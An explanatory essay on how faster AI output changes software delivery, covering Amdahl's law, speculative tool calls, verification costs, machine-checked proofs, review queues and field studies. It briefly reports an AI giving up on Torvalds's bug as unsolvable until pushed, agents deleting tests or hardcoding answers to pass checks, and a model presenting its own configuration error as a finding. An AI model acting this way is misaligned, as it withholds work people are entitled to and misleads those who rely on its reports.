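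Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026) reports that Torvalds needed 24 patches adding debugging information to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and 18 boots of the machine to find that line. An AI wrote much of the debugging code and analysed the results. In the note accompanying the fix, Torvalds calls it "a debug session from hell, enormously helped by an AI" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The AI also wrote the technical explanation of the fix. But it declared the problem unsolvable several times and proposed writing a report instead. It continued only because Torvalds insisted.

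Torvalds gives no times, but judging by the counts, the test loop seems to have taken up most of the session. Each round meant adding code, building a kernel, restarting the machine and reading what it had recorded. If building, restarting and inspecting took six minutes a round and the AI wrote for 20 minutes in all, the session would last 128 minutes. At eight times the output speed, it would last about 110 minutes, or 14% less.

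Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, discusses this session in light of a new Cerebras machine that runs one open model at 4,400 tokens per second. Nakamura argues that the hard part of debugging is deciding which observation would remove the most uncertainty, and that typing the edit rarely causes the delay. A faster model could still help with that decision if it used the speed to think longer before each boot, but it could also just reach the wrong conclusion sooner. If an AI gives up after two minutes instead of fifteen, somebody still has to tell it to continue.

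### When the shares change

The main objection to using Amdahl's law here is that it treats the rest of the job as fixed. Teams can speed up their tools, agents can overlap steps that used to run one after another, and a company may use the time it saves to do more or larger work. Each of these can raise the gain well above the limit in the table, but only under conditions that many tasks don't meet.

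Faster tools help most when a few slow commands take most of the time and the team controls them. If the tests in the 60-minute example also ran twice as fast, the 30 minutes of waiting would fall to 15 and the whole task from 33.75 minutes to 18.75, raising the gain from 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold. Since so few calls account for most tool time, a team may need to fix only a handful of commands, for example by running only the tests that a change could affect. Alderson suggests watching what an agent does repeatedly and giving it a better tool for that, such as a searchable database in place of thousands of text files. Teams can do less about delays they don't control, such as another company's website or a machine that has to restart.

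Batching, where the agent asks for several tool calls at once, has so far saved little time. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 runs by Claude and Codex agents on very long programming tasks. On average, an agent spent 9,315 seconds (over two and a half hours) in tools, and running calls in parallel saved only 54 seconds. Fewer than 10% of steps contained more than one call. Agents could probably batch more, since only four calls in one traced sequence of six had to follow one another. But an agent usually can't choose its next edit until it knows whether the last one worked.

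A more promising method is to guess the agent's next tool call and start it early. In Yu and colleagues' system, a second model predicts the call, and the software runs it in a private copy of the files. If the agent makes exactly that call, and none of the files it depends on have changed, the result is ready or already being computed. Otherwise the software discards the result and runs the agent's call normally. The system doesn't guess edits, because their content depends on what the agent has just read. The system made work 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three benchmarks.

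Starting tool calls early becomes more valuable but also harder as output gets faster. In *AOSpec*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs at several simulated output speeds. Their method, which also predicts some tool results so that the model can continue before the real ones arrive, saved 11.8% of the time at 50 tokens per second and 32.5% at 1,000. The saving grows because tools take up more of a fast agent's time. But a fast model also spends less time writing, so less of a slow test can run while it writes. Starting each call one step early could save at most 43% of the time at 50 tokens per second and at most 26% at 1,000. Starting five steps early would raise the limit at 1,000 tokens per second to 65%, but the predictor got all five steps right only 1.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting only the slow call and checking that nothing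 relevant has changed in the meantime. These gains come from replays, and a live agent might behave differently.

The remaining reply drops the assumption that the task stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with a faster computer often take on a bigger problem and run it for as long as before. Gustafson's law gives the amount of work done in the same time, compared with the slow system:

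G = (1 − q) + q × s,

where q is the share of time that the fast system spends on the part that got faster, and s is again how many times as fast that part became. Suppose an agent with eight times the output speed still works for 60 minutes, 30 of them writing. It writes as much as the slow agent would in 240 minutes. The slow agent would need 270 minutes for the whole job, so the fast one does 4.5 times as much work in the hour.

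This holds only if writing more tokens adds no waiting time. An agent that uses its extra tokens to compare designs before it edits the code may meet this condition. So may an agent that writes eight separate solutions in 30 minutes and then tests them in parallel on eight machines for another 30 minutes, provided the tests can identify the best one. If the eight solutions have to share one machine, the tests take four hours and the gain falls back to 1.8-fold, as Amdahl's law predicts.

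Debugging like Torvalds's can seldom be split cleanly across machines, because what to look for in one boot depends on what the last one showed, so extra machines would have been of limited use. Extra reasoning between boots might have helped more. If it had ruled out enough explanations to cut the number of boots from 18 to nine, it would have halved the testing time without making any boot faster.

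## Checking the output: tests, proofs and the cost of wrong answers

A fast model's output is useful only once someone has verified that it is correct, by tests, proofs, experiments or judgement. If verification takes much longer than the writing, or misses too many mistakes, faster output will do little to shorten the cycle time.

How long verification takes depends mostly on how much of it a machine can do. The table starts with the work that is easiest for a machine to check.

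| Work | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A small program confirms every step | A theorem that differs from what its author meant |
| Code with a test suite | A computer runs the tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Making a program faster or cheaper to run | A computer measures it repeatedly | Losses in situations nobody measured |
| Design of a program or a chart | An experienced person looks at it | Problems that appear only in later use |
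| Choice of a research project | Experts judge it, or somebody carries it out | How well the rejected projects would have gone |

The order is only approximate. Tests for an operating system can run for days, while a good designer can reject a cluttered chart at a glance.

### Time per accepted result

Suppose an agent writes an attempt, somebody checks it, and the two repeat this until an attempt passes. The average time per accepted result is

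T = (w + c) / a,

where w is the writing time, c is the checking time, and a is the acceptance rate, the share of attempts that pass. It takes 1/a attempts on average to get one that passes, and each attempt costs w + c.

If writing takes 10 minutes, checking takes 20, and half of the attempts pass, an accepted result takes 60 minutes on average. Writing ten times faster cuts this to 42 minutes. Raising the acceptance rate to 80% at the old speed cuts it to 37.5 minutes, less than the 40 it would take if writing were instant. But if the faster model's acceptance rate drops from 50% to 35%, an accepted result takes 60 minutes again.

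The formula assumes that attempts come one after another and that each has the same chance of passing, regardless of earlier results. In practice, an agent may do better on its second try after reading the error message from a failed test, though if it misunderstood the task, it will probably misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an acceptance rate of 50%, but retrying never helps.

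A benchmark's average success rate can hide large differences between tasks, which matters when reading it as an acceptance rate. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on ten tasks from companies' private code, with 640 scored runs. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs. If every run had the same chance of success, a company would need an average of 2.6 attempts per solved task. But with only ten tasks, a few that the model can't do at all could account for many of the failures, and a faster model would only produce more failed attempts at those.

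Acceptance rates have improved far more than ordinary output speed has. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, with human evaluators judging whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. If writing and checking times were unchanged, the formula would give a time per accepted project about a sixteenth of that at 2.5%. This overstates the benefit of retrying, since agents still can't complete some projects, but faster output alone could not reduce the time as much for work that people have to check.

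### Picking one attempt out of many

A team can also run its attempts in parallel. If each has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With a fast, reliable automatic check, a model that is usually wrong can therefore become quite dependable. Without a way to tell which attempts are right, the team has to pick one at random and will be right 20% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. If a person checks each attempt for 20 minutes, finding a right one may take over three hours.

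Many checks are automatic but imperfect. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct solution and also 5% of the wrong ones, and an agent keeps writing new solutions until one passes. On a task where 20% of its attempts are correct, the solution that passes is correct 83% of the time. On a harder task, where only 1% are correct, it is correct 17% of the time, because about five wrong solutions pass for every correct one.

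Faster output doesn't change these odds. On the harder task, it takes about 17 attempts on average to get one that passes. A team with a slow model might give up before then and look at the problem again, while a team with a fast model gets a passing but probably wrong solution within minutes.

The odds get worse if the agent works towards passing the check instead of doing the task. An agent that has to make a failing test pass can delete the test, or write code that returns the expected answer only for the inputs in the test. Hiding some tests from the agent helps against both. A similar problem arises in science when agents test ideas in simulations. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well without meeting the real objective. They recommend using simulations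 to filter out bad ideas, but not to replace experiments.

Mistakes that get past the check add a cost that the formula leaves out. If a share e of accepted results turns out to be wrong, and each takes r minutes to trace and repair, the average time becomes

T = (w + c) / a + e × r.

The team from the first example now has a fast model that writes an attempt in one minute. Because it gets far more attempts than before, the team cuts checking from 20 minutes to 5 per attempt. At the same acceptance rate, each accepted result takes 12 minutes before repairs. But if one accepted result in ten is wrong and takes eight hours to fix, repairs add an average of 48 minutes per accepted result. The total is then 60 minutes, the same as with the slow model and careful checking, assuming no mistakes got through then.

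AI now finds software flaws quickly, and companies are under pressure to fix them before attackers find them too. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes had caused recent outages. However quickly a bank finds a flaw, it still has to check that the fix doesn't stop its payments.

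### What happens to test suites when teams write more code

The largest body of data on this comes from CircleCI, a company that builds and tests other companies' software automatically. It counts workflows, each of which is one automatic run of such steps. Programmers and agents usually prepare a change on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and then merge it into the main branch, the shared version from which the company releases. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analyses 28.7 million workflows from September 2025. The average number of daily runs rose 59% in a year, but most of the increase came from the busiest teams, and most of it stayed on feature branches:

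| Change in daily runs over a year | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | +4% | +15% | −7% |
| 90th percentile | +47% | +49% | +1% |
| 95th percentile | +97% | +85% | +26% |

At the same time, the share of main-branch runs that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in over five years. After a failure, the typical team took 72 minutes to get a passing run again, 13% longer than the year before. The median workflow took 2.2 minutes, so for most teams, running the tests is quick and fixing a failure takes much longer. CircleCI calculates that a team merging five changes a day loses an extra 250 hours a year if its success rate falls from 90% to 70% and each repair takes an hour.

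These figures fit the view that checking limits the gain from writing code faster, but don't prove it. CircleCI sells a remedy for this bottleneck, and its figures don't separate changes written by AI from other changes. Runs on the main branch are a poor measure of delivered work, because a team that merges bigger changes less often will have fewer runs even if it delivers just as much. The claim that one team in twenty has learned to turn AI code into finished software is especially weak. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, points out that the average run in this top group lasts six seconds, which is hardly long enough to compile a serious program, let alone test it. The figures for the median team don't depend on that group.

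The figures have since partly recovered. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), with data from March 2026, puts the success rate on the main branch at 76.7%. The median team's feature-branch runs were up 7.7% on a year earlier, and its main-branch runs were flat. Teams may be learning to handle the extra code, or the models may be writing better code. Both sets of data predate the models and fast services of late 2026, so the balance could be different now.

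A typical change goes through about five runs before merging into the main branch, compared with 2.3 at the twenty organisations with the most main-branch runs. CircleCI says a full run takes about five minutes, and a small run of only the relevant checks, which it sells as a separate product, takes under 30 seconds. At those speeds, five full runs take about 25 minutes, while four small runs followed by a full one take about seven. An agent that writes each correction in seconds spends nearly all the remaining time waiting for these runs, so small runs save it far more time than even faster output would.

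Slow checks also cost money, because a provider may discard an agent's stored history while the agent waits. CircleCI assumes an agent has to reread 200,000 tokens after each failure. At the prices in its example, rereading them costs $0.10 if the history is still stored and $1.25 if it isn't.

### Automated review at A Place for Mom

Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so some companies also use other models as reviewers. AAIF, a Linux Foundation group for AI agents, describes how this worked at A Place for Mom, a company that helps families find care for older relatives. The company has used agents to build its Grace platform from the start, and customers have used the platform since November 2025. Over ten months the team proposed 3,478 changes and merged 2,822 of them, or 81%. Several agents reviewed each change in ten stages. The agents also planned the work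 first, kept a lasting record of the project and worked in separate copies of the code.

At an acceptance rate of 81%, a merged change takes 1.23 attempts on average. Even if every attempt succeeded, the time per merged change would fall by only 19%, so this team has more to gain from quicker writing or review than from fewer rejections. Its acceptance rate isn't directly comparable with a benchmark score, since the team chose its own tasks and may have dropped some changes for reasons other than mistakes. AAIF also doesn't report how many errors users found after release, which would show how well the ten stages work.

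Austin Brown, an engineer at the company, describes another problem, called comprehension debt. An engineer can now deliver in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand it well enough to repair it if it breaks in the middle of the night. In the formula with repairs, faster writing lowers w, which a team would notice immediately, but it may also raise r, which the team would notice only when something breaks.

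The software company Datadog handles nearly 10,000 proposed changes each week. Its AI reviewing agent looks only for risks of an outage, such as a request that could wait forever for a reply. The agent has to verify each concern before raising it, and it identifies the exact line responsible. This approach seems sensible because every false alarm wastes somebody's time, but without figures for the outages the agent has prevented or missed, it's hard to tell how much human review it can replace.

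### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, while a formal proof can cover all of them. To prove a program correct, somebody first writes a specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then writes a proof that the program meets it, in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A small proof-checking program checks every step, and the check fails if the proof contains any error.

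For decades, proving software correct was impractical because the proofs took too long to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and about three for CompCert, which translates the language C into machine code.

AI has greatly reduced this effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs, so each library already had a small test program that passed it an input and checked whether it crashed.

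OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains how the project turned these tests into proofs. Software converted each test into a specification that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. Claude then had to prove this for the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. This is harder than proving it for the code that programmers write, but it also rules out errors introduced when that code is compiled. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

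A proof attempt fails if the program has a bug. Claude used these failures to find hundreds of bugs that the generated inputs had missed, including a dangerous memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It also prepared fixes for the bugs.

These proofs guarantee only that a library never crashes, so it can still return the wrong answer. The project could cover so many libraries partly because "does not crash" means the same for all of them and the tests already existed. For most software, somebody would have to write down what the program should do, which is often the hard part. For example, a programmer might specify that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and any proof checker would accept it, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items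 as the input.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise, but the sorting example shows why they are right. They also think AI-written proofs are already very good at finding bugs. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic and had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a piece of the company's software into formal languages. He got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Finding a bug is useful even if the specification is incomplete.

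To limit how much a person has to check, gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, keeps the theorem statements in their own folder and uses separate tools to confirm that the AI's proofs establish exactly those statements. The person then has to read only the statements, which may fill a page, and can ignore the proofs, however long they are.

### Work that a machine can't reliably check

Researchers at Epoch AI have tested whether models can do Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research projects. The first round, in October, had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers gave each of six models about the same background a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help. They then graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of staff.

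No model met Epoch's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the standard on any task. Although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, the acceptance rate was zero, so running the models repeatedly would not help, and a person would have to correct the work. If writing takes 10 minutes, checking 20 and correcting 30, writing ten times faster shortens the job from 60 minutes to 51.

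Mistakes in research can also be hard to spot. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. No test would have failed, and the numbers in its report may all have been accurate. To catch the error, a reader had to ask why so many answers were missing.

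If models could recognise the best of several research ideas, a laboratory could generate hundreds and keep the good ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so 60% is weak evidence of any skill. In Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

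Suppose a judge chooses among eight proposals in a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time. The best proposal has to win three comparisons. If the judge is right 60% of the time in each comparison, the best proposal wins the tournament 22% of the time. If the judge is right 77% of the time, it wins 46% of the time, and if the judge chooses at random, it wins 12.5% of the time. A fast model could produce 800 proposals instead of eight, but a judge whose accuracy is near chance would mostly waste the extra ones.

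Hong's November test also found that models acting as judges preferred their own output to better human work. A laboratory that used the same model to write and choose proposals might therefore keep the wrong ones with some confidence.

### How far AI can speed up the checking

AI could speed up checking as well as writing. In the example with 10 minutes of writing and 20 of checking, making both ten times faster would cut the time per accepted result tenfold, from 60 minutes to 6. When a model does the checking, a fast service could speed it up directly, because the model's proofs and review comments are tokens too.

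Mathematics offers strong evidence that AI can speed up checking. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but mathematicians expected it to take years to put the whole proof into a form a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude did it in 11 days, working largely on its own, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Within the same year, a newer model did it in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). A mathematician with a new AI-written proof may soon get a machine-checked version overnight, instead of waiting months for a referee.

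For ordinary software, the evidence is more mixed. AI can write tests, review changes and prove that some kinds of crash are impossible, and small checks can finish in seconds. But a faster model doesn't shorten a test that must run for an hour, and tests written by the same model as the code may contain the same errors. A team at A Place for Mom has merged thousands of AI-written changes with heavy automated review, though this doesn't show how many mistakes remain in them.

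There is hardly any support yet for research judgement. The TASTE results show no sign that newer models choose better, although the test is small and a better-trained judge could change this quickly. Tomašev and colleagues expect uneven progress for a similar reason, with fields that can check their results by computer moving ahead of those that need physical experiments.

Models can also reduce checking by making fewer mistakes. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A person can see within seconds whether such a chart is acceptable, but finding out whether a research plan is acceptable may take weeks of work.

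## Human review and team coordination

At most software companies, a second person has to read a code change before it can go into the main branch, even if it has passed its tests. Programmers call the proposed change a pull request and call this step code review. The reviewer looks for mistakes the automated checks missed and judges whether this is the right change to make.

In the example of the web shop's login bug, the agent's fix makes the site ignore capitals in email addresses, and all the tests pass. A reviewer who has worked on the shop for years may remember that a few old accounts have addresses that differ only in their capitals. The fix could let one of those customers into another's account. No test covers this case because nobody thought of it, and the agent's instructions didn't mention it.

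Approving a change also makes somebody responsible for it. According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven’t Sped up Delivery*, Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel company Agoda, believes that whoever guides the agent and approves its work remains fully responsible for what the company releases. That person needs to understand the system well enough to repair it, and engineers gain much of this understanding by reading each other's changes.

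For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. One developer called code review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Among respondents who had also reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The shift is partly good news, because AI now removes many small mistakes before a person looks. But code authors also understand their own changes less well. Almost twice as many respondents said that authors who can't explain a change had become more common as said they had become rarer. Reviewers used to go easier on colleagues with a good record, but one interviewee now gives every change "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern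 has written the code".

### Review as a queue

Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 10 changes a day, and changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day. Let W be the average time, in working days, from a change's arrival to the end of its review. While one change is in the system, λW others arrive on average. In a steady state, λW is also the average number of changes in the system at any moment, a result that mathematicians call Little's law. A new change therefore finds λW changes ahead of it. Each of them takes a tenth of a day on average, and so does the new one:

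W = (λW + 1) / 10, which gives W = 1 / (10 − λ).

This assumes that review times vary so much that a half-finished review takes as long to complete, on average, as a new one. With more regular reviews the waits would be shorter, but they would grow in the same way:

| Changes arriving per day | Share of the time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
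| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

At 10 or more changes a day, the backlog grows without limit. Waits become long even below that rate because a reviewer can't use a quiet morning to read changes that haven't arrived yet, and has little spare time to catch up after a busy one.

Faster writing can therefore make each change take longer overall. Suppose five programmers each need a day to write a change, and the reviewer receives five a day. A change takes 1.2 days from the start of writing to approval. With a faster agent, each programmer needs 0.56 days per change, and the team sends nine a day. Review now takes a full day, so the total rises to 1.56 days. The team delivers 80% more changes, but each one takes 30% longer. If the programmers speed up slightly more and send 9.9 a day, each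 change takes 10.5 days.

Near the limit, a small increase in the reviewer's capacity helps just as much. If nine changes arrive a day and an AI assistant lets the reviewer handle 12 a day instead of 10, the average time a change takes to get through review falls from a day to a third of a day. Such a team gains far more from slightly faster review than from much faster writing, provided it doesn't fill the new capacity with more changes.

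Real teams don't let a backlog grow forever. Authors stop writing to help with reviews, a manager assigns another reviewer, or the reviewer reads less carefully. Less careful reading keeps the queue short, so a company can have a serious shortage of reviewers even if its measured review times barely change.

### A ten-day feature

Review is only one of the steps between an idea and its use. Suppose the web shop wants to let customers save a second delivery address. This invented schedule shows how long the feature takes before and after coding becomes eight times as fast:

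| Step | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the feature should do | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agreeing it with the payments and warehouse teams | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 2 | 0.25 |
| Code review | 1 | 1 |
| Staging, or testing on a copy of the live site | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trial with a few customers and their feedback | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for the next release | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8.25** |

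The feature arrives 1.75 days sooner, but it would still take eight days even if coding were instant, as Amdahl's law implies. A longer review queue could easily cancel this gain. The shop's reviewer receives nine changes a day and can handle ten, so review takes one day, including the wait. If faster coding leads the team to send just 7% more changes, or just over 9.6 a day, review takes 2.75 days and the feature takes ten days again.

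For many companies, the steps after coding take longer than in the example. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the annual survey by its research group DORA, asked how long code takes to get from a finished edit to successful use. About 24% of respondents needed less than a day, 32% between a day and a week, and 44% more than a week. For the 15% who needed over a month, cutting an agent's coding time from an hour to five minutes would hardly change the total time.

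AI can shorten some other steps. A fast agent can build a working prototype during a meeting, so the payments team can discuss a working screen instead of a document. If this halved the first two steps, it would save 1.25 days, nearly as much as the eightfold gain in coding saves. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed is trying to have the team review the design and the code together for this reason. Stern expects reaching agreement to become the main work of software teams, and thinks small teams will have an advantage because five people can settle the details of a feature in a way that fifteen usually can't.

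Customers still need time to try the feature, and someone has to decide how to act on their answers. Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC* argues that once review and release keep pace with coding, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to build. Develocity sells software for the earlier bottlenecks, but the conclusion follows from the schedule, because the shop would still need 4.5 days even if coding, review, staging and the wait for a release all took no time.

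### What field studies have measured

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In the first half of 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

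METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI (about 1.2 times as fast) for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less time (about 1.04 times as fast) for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include a 9% slowdown, so AI may have made no difference.

METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. For these reasons, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable for current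 AI.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of 6% and tries to correct for the missing tasks and people. Even with assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, the estimate is only about 20%. But the trial tested the AI of late 2025, and agents have become much more capable since.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about a whole company. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer merged, and the company put no limit on the use of AI tools. Developers adopted the tools at different times, so the researchers could compare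 each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer wrote 44.3 changes in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. After removing effects shared by all developers in the same month, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold gain to AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. Agents may struggle more with old code because much of the knowledge about it exists only in people's heads, but the newer codebases also use more modern technology, which could help explain the difference.

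The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers writing code. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes. The changes themselves also grew:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
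| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By the queue formula, a reviewer who could handle ten changes a day and used to receive five would have faced an ever-growing backlog once the load doubled. Even at five a day, the larger size of the new changes would have slowed reviews. If reading time grows in proportion to length, the reviewer could handle only 5.7 of them a day, and the average review time would rise from 0.2 days to 1.4. Yet the average review time rose by only about 12% when a developer adopted AI. The company avoided long waits largely by having people review a smaller share of the changes and comment on fewer of them.

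Newman and colleagues found signs of the same pressure at a much larger company. In their survey, 56% of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Overly large changes had become more common according to 60% and less common according to 13%. Respondents also reported how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, with 47% saying it happened more often now and 19% less often.

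Most respondents thought AI had made their own reviewing faster and better. But those who used it for reviews had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with a heavy load are more likely to turn to AI.

Public projects don't show the same bottleneck. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found only negligible differences between agents' and people's pull requests in time to merge and number of comments. This suggests that reviewing AI-written code isn't always slow. It doesn't show what happens when the number of changes triples, because both kinds of change wait in the same queue, and a longer queue would delay both while keeping the difference between them small.

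In Google's 2025 survey, people who used AI more reported higher delivery throughput, but also more failed releases and urgent repairs, and no less friction in their work. The 2024 survey had linked more AI use to slightly lower throughput, so companies may be learning to turn extra code into finished software. According to Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), companies should expect a temporary dip in productivity while developers learn the tools and spend extra time checking the output. It gives the example of a developer whose code piles up waiting for a manual security review.

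*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, draws on more recent data from 22 million automated runs in August 2026. Success rates on the main branch had recovered and teams repaired failures sooner, but most teams weren't delivering any faster. The daily number of active runs on feature branches had grown 40% since the first quarter, which CircleCI takes as a sign of more unfinished work. If the number of unfinished changes did rise 40% while a team delivered at the same rate, Little's law implies that the average change would take 40% longer.

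Other vendors report far larger effects, but their figures deserve less weight. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, found that median review time rose 441.5% as teams used more AI. Its *How to use DORA's AI ROI calculator* adds that incidents per pull request rose 242.7% and monthly incidents 57.9%. If both incident figures described the same teams, pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but Faros found that developers merged considerably more. The averages must come from different calculations, and it's hard to say what they mean for a typical team.

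In a survey by Atlassian, another seller of software for developers, the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). Checking and correcting AI output may be using up the time saved. Developers may also have become so used to AI that they no longer compare their work with how they did it before.

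### The case for reading less code

Some experienced developers have responded by dropping human review for most of their work. In *Shipping at Inference-Speed*, Steinberger writes that the amount of software he can create is "now mostly limited by inference time and hard thinking", where inference time is the time the model takes to run. He says he rarely reads code any more. He watches the agent's output stream past, looks at key parts, and sends changes straight to the main branch. He works on three to eight projects at once.

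His claim is plausible because a developer who works alone can skip most of the ten-day schedule. Suppose such a developer thinks about a feature for half a day, has an agent work on it for two days, and releases it immediately. If the agent becomes eight times as fast, the cycle time falls from 2.5 days to 0.75, making the developer more than three times as fast, while the web shop's team becomes only 1.2 times as fast with the same gain in coding. Thinking would then take up two thirds of the solo developer's cycle, so the "hard thinking" in Steinberger's sentence would soon become the main limit. He already avoids much of the waiting by switching between projects, so part of the benefit of faster output would be less switching, which might improve his work without increasing the amount.

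Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta whose practice Osmani describes, runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel and releases around 40 changes a day. Reviewing that many would take more than four full-time reviewers at ten changes a day each. Chen concentrates on writing detailed plans that the agents follow for hours, and automated checks run on the code before it merges. The plans partly answer the objection about intent, because a person has decided what each change is for before any agent writes it. But this process can't catch requirements that the plan leaves out, such as the old accounts in the login example.

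A few companies have made it official policy to skip human review of code. StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to computer systems, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The guidelines of the security organisation OWASP and the Linux distribution Debian instead require a human to review every change.

Sarah Chieng, who heads developer experience at Cerebras, instead advises making small changes with fast models, which would keep developers reading the code. In the talk that AI Engineer describes, she suggests that a developer steer two or three agents at once, limit how many lines each may change at a time, and stop an agent as soon as its approach looks wrong.

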